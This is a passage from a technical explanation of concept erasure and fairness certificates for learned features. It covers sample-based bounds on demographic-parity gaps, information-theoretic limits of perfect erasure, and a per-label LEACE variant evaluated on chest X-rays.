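where ĝ is the gap in the sample. If the lender has 20 cells, 10,000 people per group and a measured gap of 0.03, the true gap is at most about 0.10. No classifier, however complex, can then guess the group from the cells with more than about 55% accuracy in this population. The limit is looser than a probe's confidence interval, but it covers every possible probe.

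An ordinary network gives almost every person a different Z, so there are about as many cells as people and the bound is uninformative. A sharper inequality would not help, because the groups could still alternate in stripes too narrow for the sample to reveal. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021) proved that a finite sample can certify demographic parity for a representation only if the χ² mutual information between the input and the representation, a measure of their dependence, is finite. This measure is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous outputs.

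Adding random noise to the features makes it finite, because the noise blurs together any stripes narrower than itself. The noise has to remain whenever anyone uses the features. It also blurs fine distinctions that the task may need, so this kind of certificate can reduce accuracy.

### What perfect erasure has to remove

Even an ideal eraser with unlimited data loses something. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) studied these losses in *Fundamental limits of perfect concept erasure*, using information theory. A basic limit follows from the definition of mutual information. If Z′ is computed from Z alone and is independent of A, then

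I(Z′; Z) ≤ H(Z) − I(Z; A)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the original features, and I measures shared information in bits. The eraser must therefore give up at least as much information as the features contained about the attribute.

Perfect erasure may have to remove far more information than this limit requires. The lender's postcode contains 1 bit of information, 0.28 bits of which concern the group, so the limit would allow the eraser to keep 0.72 bits. But any output that is more common in the north than in the south is also more common in the northern-majority group. An output can therefore be independent of the group only if it is independent of the postcode, so perfect erasure removes the entire bit.

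He, Li and colleagues prove another limit that applies whenever the label and the attribute are associated. Suppose a score averages m₁ among repayers and m₀ among defaulters, whichever group they belong to. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, the groups' average scores differ by 0.2(m₁ − m₀). Making the group averages equal therefore forces m₁ = m₀, and the score no longer separates repayers from defaulters on average. The score can have equal group averages and still separate them only if its average differs between groups among people with the same label. Erasing the attribute in the whole population therefore creates or preserves leakage within labels, unless the features lose their linear information about the label.

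The chest X-rays show how an audit can miss this. After LEACE, a probe could still detect which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. But a probe without access to the diagnosis predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would. From that result, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the features added no information beyond the diagnosis.

He, Li and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the groups' averages within each label instead of overall. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear diagnosis model had lost to LEACE, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The edited features can still reveal chest tubes through the diagnosis, so the method suits only a data holder who accepts that leak.
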